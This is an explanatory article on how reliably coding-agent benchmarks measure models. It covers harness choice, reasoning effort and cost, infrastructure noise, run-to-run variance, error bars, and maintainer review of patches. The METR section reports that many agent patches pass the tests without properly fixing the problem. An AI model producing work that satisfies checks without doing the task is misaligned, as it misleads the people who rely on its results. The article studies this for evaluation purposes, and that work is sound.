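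These findings are compatible with those showing larger effects. The biggest controlled effects appear where a harness allows failures, such as an overflowing context window, a reply cut off halfway, or a tool the model doesn't know how to use. Mature harnesses avoid most of these failures, and strong models recover from many of the rest. Liu and Han's result is also limited because a model that solves more than 93% of the tasks in every harness has almost no room to score higher with a better one, whereas Opus 4.6 had plenty of room on Terminal-Bench.

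### When the order reverses

If a good harness added five points to every model, evaluators could pick any harness and still rank the models correctly. But a harness can suit one model better than another. Two of the models that Fan and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified show how much this can matter:

| Tools available | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool set | 65.8% | 68.6% | Mistral, by 2.8 |
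| Command line only | 69.4% | 45.4% | Nemotron, by 24.0 |

Each score in such a table splits into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The four scores average 62.3. Nemotron's two scores average 67.6, so its model effect is +5.3 and Mistral's is −5.3. The two scores with the full tool set average 67.2, so its harness effect is +4.9. If these effects added up, Nemotron would score 62.3 + 5.3 + 4.9 = 72.5 with the full tool set. It scored 65.8, and the 6.7-point difference is the interaction. Mistral, with the same tools, scored 6.7 points more than the sum predicts. With the other harness, Nemotron scored 6.7 points more than the sum predicts and Mistral scored 6.7 points less.

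Nemotron's lead over Mistral is therefore 2 × (5.3 − 6.7) = −2.8 in the first row and 2 × (5.3 + 6.7) = 24.0 in the second. In a table with two models and two harnesses, the models' ranking reverses between harnesses whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect.

Nemotron leads by 10.6 points if the two rows are weighted equally. Mistral would lead if the command-line row counted for less than about 10% of the total (2.8 / 26.8). The data doesn't determine the weights, so any ranking of these two models depends on a decision about harnesses.

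Mistral's 2.8-point lead comes from 14 tasks in a single run and could be luck, but a swing of nearly 27 points could not. The cause of the swing is fairly clear, because a third of Mistral's runs with only the command line ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% with the full tool set. On Terminal-Bench, where Mistral did most of its work through the command line anyway, removing the other tools improved its score, and Nemotron led with or without them.

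The ranking of the leading commercial models may also depend on the harness. In CAIS's runs with Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%. In the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. Comparing these two sets of scores is a less clean test, because the companies' runs may have differed from CAIS's in more than the harness. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 with Codex, the score was three points below OpenAI's figure.

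Liu and Han found that the best harness depends on the model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, mostly on tasks of ordinary difficulty, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. The best harness may also depend on the type of task. In Arjmandi's study, Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the results, and the study included only 19 contest problems, so the finding needs a new test.

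Training probably causes some of these differences, because a model can learn habits specific to the harness it trained in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl argue that, because the harness affects scores, coding benchmarks do not measure what their labels suggest. A result such as "Model M, 65% on SWE-bench Verified" is a score for a whole system, they write, so comparing two such results means comparing two systems. They also point out that many programmers now use agents inside a larger system that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them to several agents and reviews the results. Benchmarks hold these steps fixed or leave them out.

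They are right about what the score describes. Their further claim, that any one component can matter as much as moving to the next model generation, is less well supported, because their main example is the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where each entry was tuned separately. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which five harnesses running the same model spanned 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8. A group of twelve will usually have a wider range than a group of five, but the model still seems to account for more of the score than the choice among good harnesses.

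### Effort and price

Reasoning effort can also change the gap between two models' scores. According to the newsletter Critical Insights, Cognition's FrontierCode chart shows Claude Fable 5 scoring about 11.5% on low effort and about 31% on maximum, while GPT-5.5 stays between 5% and 6% at every setting. Fable 5's lead is about 6 points on low effort and about 25 on maximum. Running both models at the same named setting doesn't solve this, because each company defines its own levels and one company's "high" may use far more computation than another's.

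Testing a model at its default settings can considerably understate its ability. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project, tested the cheap model Luna on the project's own programming tasks. Luna solved 73% at its default medium effort and around 86% at high effort, and this result held over four rounds of testing.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranks either first or third against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, depending on the harness and effort setting used for those two models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at maximum effort (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex at "xhigh" (65). Composer beat both rivals when they ran at lower effort, and also when they ran in Cursor's harness.

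More effort also costs more, so readers can learn little about value from a score reported without its price. Cursor calculates the cost of a task from the number of tokens used and the developer's published prices, with separate rates for new input, input written to a cache, input read from it, and output. Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that buyers should compare cost per task rather than price per token, because an expensive model may need fewer tokens for the same problem.

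The three models at the top of the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* show how far token use and dollar cost can diverge. All three ran at maximum effort.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 42.7% | 7.3 billion | $5,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 34.6% | 5.8 billion | $4,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 34.1% | 3.6 billion | $6,500 |

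GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 solved nearly the same number of tasks. Fable 5 used 38% fewer tokens but cost over 60% more. Which model uses fewer tokens also depends on which tokens one counts. GPT-5.6 Sol uses fewer output tokens on a chart from Terminal-Bench, but it takes more steps. Each step sends the whole history to the model again, which adds to the total in Snorkel AI's table.

The launch of FrontierCode in June 2026 raised the same problem. On its 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, each at its best effort setting. Cognition said that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens and offered the better balance of cost and ability. If the factor of four held on average and tokens cost the same, GPT-5.5 would have scored almost twice as many points per dollar. But a buyer can't turn those savings into a higher score, because more effort barely helps GPT-5.5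 on this benchmark and a second attempt often fails on the same tasks as the first. A buyer with very hard tasks would still choose Opus 4.8, though GPT-5.5 might be a reasonable choice for routine work.

The harness also affects cost, often more than it affects the score. Vats and Golev found that tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. In Liu and Han's runs with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But sending fewer tokens of instructions doesn't guarantee a lower cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps per task there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

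Cost figures can be wrong, too. Arjmandi first reported that Opus 4.8 cost 2.6 times as much per solved task in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness, but the logging software had counted cached text twice for deepagents. The corrected ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6. Because 58 runs left no usage record, it is still unclear which harness was cheaper.

### One harness for all, or each developer's own

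To compare models, evaluators usually run them all in the same harness, as Datacurve does for DeepSWE and CAIS for SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierSWE uses its own minimal harness and sets every model to maximum effort. Any difference in score then comes from the models, apart from chance and how well each model works with that harness. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for such comparisons and warns that customising one for each model can lead evaluators to keep adjusting it until the score goes up.

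A common harness still favours some models over others. Choosing a bare command line because it seems simple and fair favours Nemotron over Mistral by 24 points. A common harness can also understate a model's ability, as Terminus-2 did for every OpenAI model in CAIS's table, and that error matters most to safety teams. The penalty may be small for strong recent models. Opus 5.5 lost about two points on Verified in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 5 leads Terminal-Bench 3.0 in that same small harness.

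The alternative is to run each model in its native harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses used and reports each model's score at its best effort level. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists each combination of agent, model and settings separately, with its cost, token use and running time. These scores describe products that people can buy, but they don't show why one product beats another, so a reader may credit the model for a gain that came from a better prompt.

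A model does not always score highest in its native harness. Opus 4.6 got the lowest of its nine Terminal-Bench scores with Claude Code, and on SWE-Bench Pro it scored 3.3 points higher when CAIS ran it with a plain terminal than Anthropic had reported. Native harnesses also keep changing. Liu and Han report that popular ones have more than two releases a day, and cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness did not significantly raise its score but nearly doubled its token use. Two native scores from different months may therefore come from different software, even if the product and model names are the same.

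Running every model in both a shared harness and its developer's own would show how much each score depends on the harness, at roughly twice the cost. CAIS did this for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's. Its results show that GPT-5.4 scores 4.2 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, but not whether Opus 4.6 scores higher or lower in Terminus-2 than in Claude Code.

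## Machines, chance and small samples

Two runs with the same model, harness and tasks can get different scores. One machine may have had more memory, or the model may have made luckier choices in one run. Even a perfectly repeatable score would depend on which 66 or 500 tasks the benchmark's makers happened to pick.

### Memory, time and crashes

Each Terminal-Bench task specifies the memory and processor power its container should have. In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how scores change when evaluators enforce those figures more or less strictly. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six resource configurations on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running containers. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the tightest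 and the most generous configuration. The p-value is below 0.01, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

The tightest configuration guaranteed the specified amount of memory and allowed no more. If a program briefly needed a little extra, the system killed it. The rate of such infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% when containers could use three times the specified resources. The benchmark score did not detectably change over that range (p = 0.40), so many of the attempts that crashed would probably have failed anyway.

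Scores rose when agents had more than three times the specified resources. The error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, so avoiding crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. The rest came from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. For instance, an agent with plenty of memory can install a large data-analysis library, while one with little memory may have to write the functions it needs by hand.

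A generous resource limit therefore makes the test easier and favours heavier methods, while a tight one favours efficient ones. Either could suit a benchmark, as long as every agent faces the same limit. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit for each task. They should be far enough apart to prevent spurious crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos Preview with a limit of three times the guaranteed amount, according to the web page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

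The benchmark's maintainers have since dealt with much of this problem. Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks in version 2.0 with limits so tight that at least one valid approach could not consistently finish. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method and ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources to find settings that no longer affect the score. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

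A badly built environment can lower scores far more than a tight memory limit. The Centre for Software Excellence tested FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks that ask for new features in Python projects. In the released environment, the gold patches passed 37.3% of the time on average. A first round of repairs to the installed software raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%. After further repairs, and with one task removed, the gold patches passed 99.8% of the time.

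### The same agent, run ten times

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration. It tested every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the two settings were the one recommended for each model and zero. Each of the twelve configurations ran ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

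The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in the R2E-Gym harness. A developer who tested it once, made a change that had no effect and tested it again could have measured a five-point improvement. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across the configurations.

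Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, because servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which token ranks first. The standard deviation at temperature zero still exceeded 1.5 points in some configurations. In two runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for a class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. In the first run, the model then searched a single file and later inserted its new method in a place that broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

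Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the evaluator is testing. In one harness, it lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview (a model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark) from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Repeating the run and averaging is the better remedy, but detecting small improvements takes many repeats. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs of each. The three models are weaker than today's best, and an agent that passes nearly everything has less room to vary, but longer tasks give an early difference between runs more steps to grow.

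### One pass, any pass, every pass

The same randomness means that an agent's usefulness depends on how many tries it gets. Besides pass@1 and pass@k, some evaluators report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − 0.3ᵏ and pass^k = 0.7ᵏ

| Attempts (k) | At least one passes (pass@k) | All pass (pass^k) |
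|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, or a safety team that wants to know what an agent can achieve given repeated attempts. Pass^k is more relevant to a company that wants to run the same kind of job every night with nobody checking the result.

A reader can't work out a benchmark's pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts passes) or pass^k (the chance that all k pass) from its average score. DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 in R2E-Gym was 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. For a task with c passes in n attempts, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of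 possible groups of k attempts that contain only passes, and then average the estimates over all tasks.

### How wide the margin is

Most readers care less about the benchmark's own tasks than about similar ones that the agent has yet to see. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. The score can then miss the agent's true average for two reasons: the sample may contain unusually easy or hard tasks, and the agent may be lucky or unlucky on the tasks it gets. For n tasks with k attempts each,

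variance of the score = (variance of task pass rates + mean within-task variance / k) / n

The first term measures how much the agent's chance of passing differs from task to task, and the second measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. If an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average.

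With one attempt per task, the two terms always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. At a score of 50% that is 0.25, so

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) = 0.98 / √n

This gives a margin of about 12 points either way for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, about 10 points for the 89 tasks of version 2.1, and about 4 points for both the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro.

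Extra attempts shrink only the second term. How much that helps depends on the agent, but Miller works through a simple case in which pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance of the pass rates is then 1/12 and the mean within-task variance 1/6. Putting these into the formula gives the following margins, in percentage points:

| Tasks | One attempt each | Five attempts each | Unlimited attempts |
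|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 89 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 731 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

However many times an agent repeats a 66-task benchmark, its score has a margin of error of at least seven points, because repeating the same tasks doesn't measure how the agent would do on others. With five attempts at each task, the margin is 8.2 points. Using those 330 attempts on 330 different tasks would reduce it to 5.4.

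Repeating each task sometimes adds almost no precision. *SWE-rebench V2* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 36.1% of its attempts at 60 Python tasks, with three attempts per task, and solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once. That is 65 passes in 180 attempts and 22 tasks solved, so all three attempts agreed on 59 of the 60 tasks. The 95% interval for the pass rate is 24.0% to 48.3%, about what a single attempt at each task would have given. DeepSWE-preview is much less consistent. One of its runs on 500 tasks has a total standard error of 2.1 points, and run-to-run variation, with a measured standard deviation of 1.5 points, accounts for about half of the corresponding variance.

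*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two components data noise and prediction noise, and points out that someone who cares only about the specific tasks in a benchmark can ignore data noise. The nine runs Bjarnason and colleagues recommend do not account for data noise. They can show that one agent beats another by two points on those 500 tasks, but not that it would do so on 500 others.

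### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The margin for the difference between two agents would be wider still if each had its own random set of tasks. Leaderboards usually give them the same set, which cancels part of the luck: if the sample contains too many hard tasks, both scores fall. In Miller's notation,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. An evaluator has to compare results task by task to benefit from it. With one attempt per task, the tasks that both agents pass or both fail contribute nothing to the lead. If only A solves b of the n tasks and only B solves c, A's lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

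Suppose agent A solves 300 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 285, a lead of three points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of 6.1 points on that lead. If A alone solved 35 tasks and B alone solved 20, comparing the agents task by task reduces the margin to 2.9 points, slightly less than the lead. If A alone solved 60 and B alone solved 45, the margin is 4.0 points and the same lead falls within it. Readers can't tell which case applies from the totals, so they can't judge a close result from a leaderboard that publishes nothing else.

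In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu used DeepSWE's public data to compare GPT-5.5, which scored 67%, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 54%. Over four attempts per task, GPT-5.5 had the higher pass rate on 57 tasks, Opus 4.8 had the higher rate on 22, and they tied on 34. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 trials, so chance is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's lead on tasks like these. However, Luu found that hardly any of the tasks resembled Luu's own work, and considers the score meaningless for judging how well the agents would do that work.

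The top entries on SWE-bench Verified are often tied, which leaves no lead to test. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 254 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards and found that the first two entries on Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks.

### Why 500 tasks can count as fewer

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 from only 12 repositories, and nearly half come from Django. An agent that knows Django well, or that can't get Django's tests to run, will gain or lose on many tasks at once. For equal groups of m tasks, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

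1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same group. With ten repositories of 50 tasks each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The margin at a 50% score then rises from 4.4 points to 8.1, as if the benchmark had 145 independent tasks. That correlation is only an illustration, but Miller measured the effect on tests outside coding. Allowing for related questions made the standard error 10% larger on one reading test and three times as large on another.

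In Lewis's harness experiment, the strength of the evidence depends on whether results are counted by task or by repository. The version that trimmed old outputs did better on 34 Verified tasks and worse on 5. If the tasks were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about twice in a million trials. When the results are grouped by repository, the trimming version did better in six, worse in none and equally well in five. The p-value for that comparison, adjusted for multiple tests, was 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trimming version also did better in each of 11 SWE-Bench Pro repositories, which makes the improvement hard to dismiss, but the evidence from Verified alone is much weaker than the 34-to-5 split suggests.

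Evaluators can account for this dependence in their margins of error by resampling whole repositories. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests agents on requests worded like those of real users, does this 10,000 times. Each time, it draws a random set of repositories, keeps all the tasks from each, and recalculates the result. The spread of the 10,000 results gives the margin of error.

Another option is to give every repository equal weight, so that Django no longer dominates. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) does this for the ten leading entries on Verified and finds most of the 45 pairwise orderings unresolved. One entry, which uses Claude Opus 4.5, scores 76.8% with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%. This interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 500 independent tasks, partly because a repository with very few tasks now counts as much as Django.

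### Is a three-point lead evidence of a better agent?

On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8% (±3.1 points), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows with 61.8% (±2.9). Both ran in Claude Code at maximum effort, on tasks with calibrated resources, so the harness and the machines are unlikely to explain the gap. Opus passed 214 of its 330 attempts and Sonnet passed 204, with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks.

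Leaderboards use "plus or minus" to mean different things. For the top entry on version 2.1, Terminal-Bench reports a margin of 1.2 points, which looks like one standard error, while Snorkel AI reports 2.3, which looks like a 95% margin. On version 4.0, Snorkel AI says the margin reflects run-to-run variance. A margin of 3.1 points there is too large to be one standard error for 330 pass-or-fail attempts, so it is probably a 95% margin too.

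With random variation between runs alone, the difference between the two agents' scores then has a margin of error of √(3.1² + 2.9²) = 4.2 points. The lead is smaller than that, so Sonnet 5.5 could plausibly come out ahead if both agents attempted the same 66 tasks again.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, by an amount that depends on how closely the agents' pass rates agree from task to task. Subtracting the run-to-run part from the total variance leaves a variance of about 0.155 for each agent's task pass rates. The squared standard error from run-to-run luck is 0.00047. If the two sets of pass rates have a correlation of 0.9, the margin is

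1.96 × √(2 × 0.155 × (1 − 0.9) / 66 + 0.00047) = 6.0 points

With a correlation of 0.8, the margin is 7.4 points. The three-point lead is about half of either margin, so it is only weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is the better agent. For someone with no prior opinion, the lead makes the odds about four or five to one that Opus 5.5 would do better on a larger pool of similar tasks. To bring the margin down to three points, the benchmark would need about 260 tasks at the higher correlation or 400 at the lower one, with five attempts at each task. The difference in cost is more informative for a buyer choosing between these two agents, since the full run cost $4,700 with Opus 5.5 and $7,300 with Sonnet 5.5.

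Larger gaps on the same leaderboard support firmer conclusions. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points, more than run-to-run luck would easily produce, so it would probably win again on these tasks. Whether it would also win on other tasks depends on the correlation. Its 20-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is far outside all these margins.

Close leads are still hard to interpret with newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first on the same 66 tasks with 67.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. With three attempts per task, that lead amounts to six passes out of 198. Anthropic's rule of thumb, as reported in gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), is to be sceptical of leads below three points. On a benchmark with only 66 tasks, a reader should be sceptical of leads below about six points.

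## Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

More runs and tasks make a pass rate more precise, but a pass still means only that the code satisfied some tests. Programmers who hand work to an agent need a change they can accept into their project. They also judge it on things tests rarely check, such as whether the next person to edit the code will understand it.

### Maintainers review the patches that passed

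In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, so that the maintainers could review it on GitHub as they normally would. They reviewed 296 AI patches, about 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them where each patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

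Some of the rules favoured the agents. METR deleted stray debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged every one of them. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats the 68% as a measure of how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, and divides the agents' results by it:

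adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

The adjusted score divides the share of an agent's patches that maintainers would merge by the share of human patches they would merge, which is 68%. If they would merge the agent's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. Test scores need no such adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

Acceptance was on average 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. The adjustment divides the raw acceptance rate, x, by 0.68, so x/0.68 − x = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7. The average raw acceptance rate was therefore about 22.7%.

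| Average over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 57.6% |
| Maintainers accept it, adjusted | 33.4% |
| Maintainers accept it, raw | 22.7% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, which gives the 68% rate a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The gap would be 16 points with a baseline of 55% and 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which have been part of their projects for years. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers never accepted a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of the bad ones,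 the adjusted share of passing patches that deserve merging would drop from 58% to 55%.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But it did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than METR's check found. If maintainers would accept more of the failed patches, the gap would be smaller.

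None of these corrections is likely to close the gap, which appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups. Some patches were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the reported problem but broke something else. The most serious failures passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Stricter tests could catch many of these failures, but tests are much less suited to catching poor code quality.

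The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Maintainers found Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though many of its failures had shifted from failed tests to poor code quality, a less serious problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models, so two agents with similar test scores could produce code that needs quite different amounts of cleanup.

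METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change until the maintainer is satisfied. Better prompts might also have prevented many complaints about style. The maintainers had no automatic checks to help them. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current agents.

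The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

METR connects the gap to its early 2025 finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models could then solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. The slowdown is a little less surprising if many passing patches still need rework.

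### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a grader

Maintainers cannot review every attempt by every new model, so FrontierCode is meant to record their judgment once, as a list of checks that a computer can apply to any patch. Cognition worked with more than 20 developers who maintain 36 open-source projects between them, and each wrote the criteria for tasks from their own project.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge the change until the author fixed the problem. They include correct behaviour and sometimes speed or the size of the change. The rest are non-blocking and cover matters such as readability. For each attempt,

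score = 0 if any blocker fails; otherwise, weight of the criteria met / total weight

A patch that clears every blocker and meets criteria worth 70% of the weight scores 0.7. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which counts that patch as a full pass. An agent's average score therefore cannot exceed its pass rate, so a FrontierCode score of 45% means the agent cleared every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts.

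Ordinary hidden tests check behaviour, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. FrontierCode adds several less common methods.

One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. A test that passes there does not detect the bug. This is a useful minimum but easy to meet, because a test that merely calls a newly added function also fails on the old code.

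Other checks limit the scope of a change, such as which files the agent may edit, how many lines it may add or whether an edit must stay inside one function. Some projects care about this because small changes are easier to review. But a fixed line limit can be as arbitrary as the one Luu criticised in Senior SWE-Bench.

For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the agent's solution. If the agent chose a different function name from the reference, the model changes the name in the test and then runs it. This would have helped with pylint-4551, where solutions failed if they used any name other than get_annotation. But the model may also change a test so that it no longer catches a real fault, so someone has to check its edits as carefully as the original tests.

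Finally, a judge model reads the patch and scores it against a written criterion, such as whether the code follows an existing pattern in the project. Judges also make errors, and Fiedler's experiments showed that these errors can differ between the models being graded. Cognition tries to limit these errors before a task enters the benchmark. The task's author tries to pass with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference to see if the criteria reject it. The author also has to write four solutions of different quality, whose scores should range from 0 to 100%. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

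Cognition says this work gave its benchmark an error rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Its announcement describes the figure once as a reduction in false positives (wrong solutions accepted) and once as a reduction in all misclassifications. These are different claims, because a strict benchmark can accept few wrong solutions while rejecting many right ones. The tasks are unreleased, so outsiders cannot determine which claim is true. Cognition also sells a coding agent and has an interest in making its benchmark look better than a competitor's. Epoch AI, which reviews the quality of benchmarks, labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

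### The LOG_WARNING task

One task that Cognition did publish shows how a blocker can fail code that works. The task uses a C++ program called jsonschema, which prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must create a helper called LOG_WARNING that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the output channel for messages about problems. The agent must then use it for all the program's warnings.

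Some warnings run over several lines. The blocker requires the whole message to go through the helper, as in this simplified version:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
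```

std::cerr is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But if a maintainer later changed the helper to send warnings to a log file, the first line of each warning in the second version would go to the file while the rest still appeared on the screen.

The requirement is reasonable because the request was to put all warning logs behind the helper, and the second line of a warning is part of the warning. Preventing that kind of split is also a good reason to have a helper. In the agent's defence, another sentence in the request calls for the helper wherever the program prints "warning:" followed by a message, and only the first line has that prefix. The accompanying guidelines cover tests, formatting and branches but not multi-line messages.

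The penalty is harder to defend. In a normal review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the author would fix the problem in a few minutes. FrontierCode gives the patch zero, the same score as one that doesn't compile. That score suits a user who wants to merge an agent's work without reading it, but for a user who reviews every change anyway, it understates how much of the work the agent has done.

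### What the scores show

The June 2026 launch used three nested sets of tasks: all 150, the hardest 100, and the hardest 50. Cognition ran each model five times at every reasoning effort and reported the model's score at its best setting.

| Model | Hardest 50 | Hardest 100 | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

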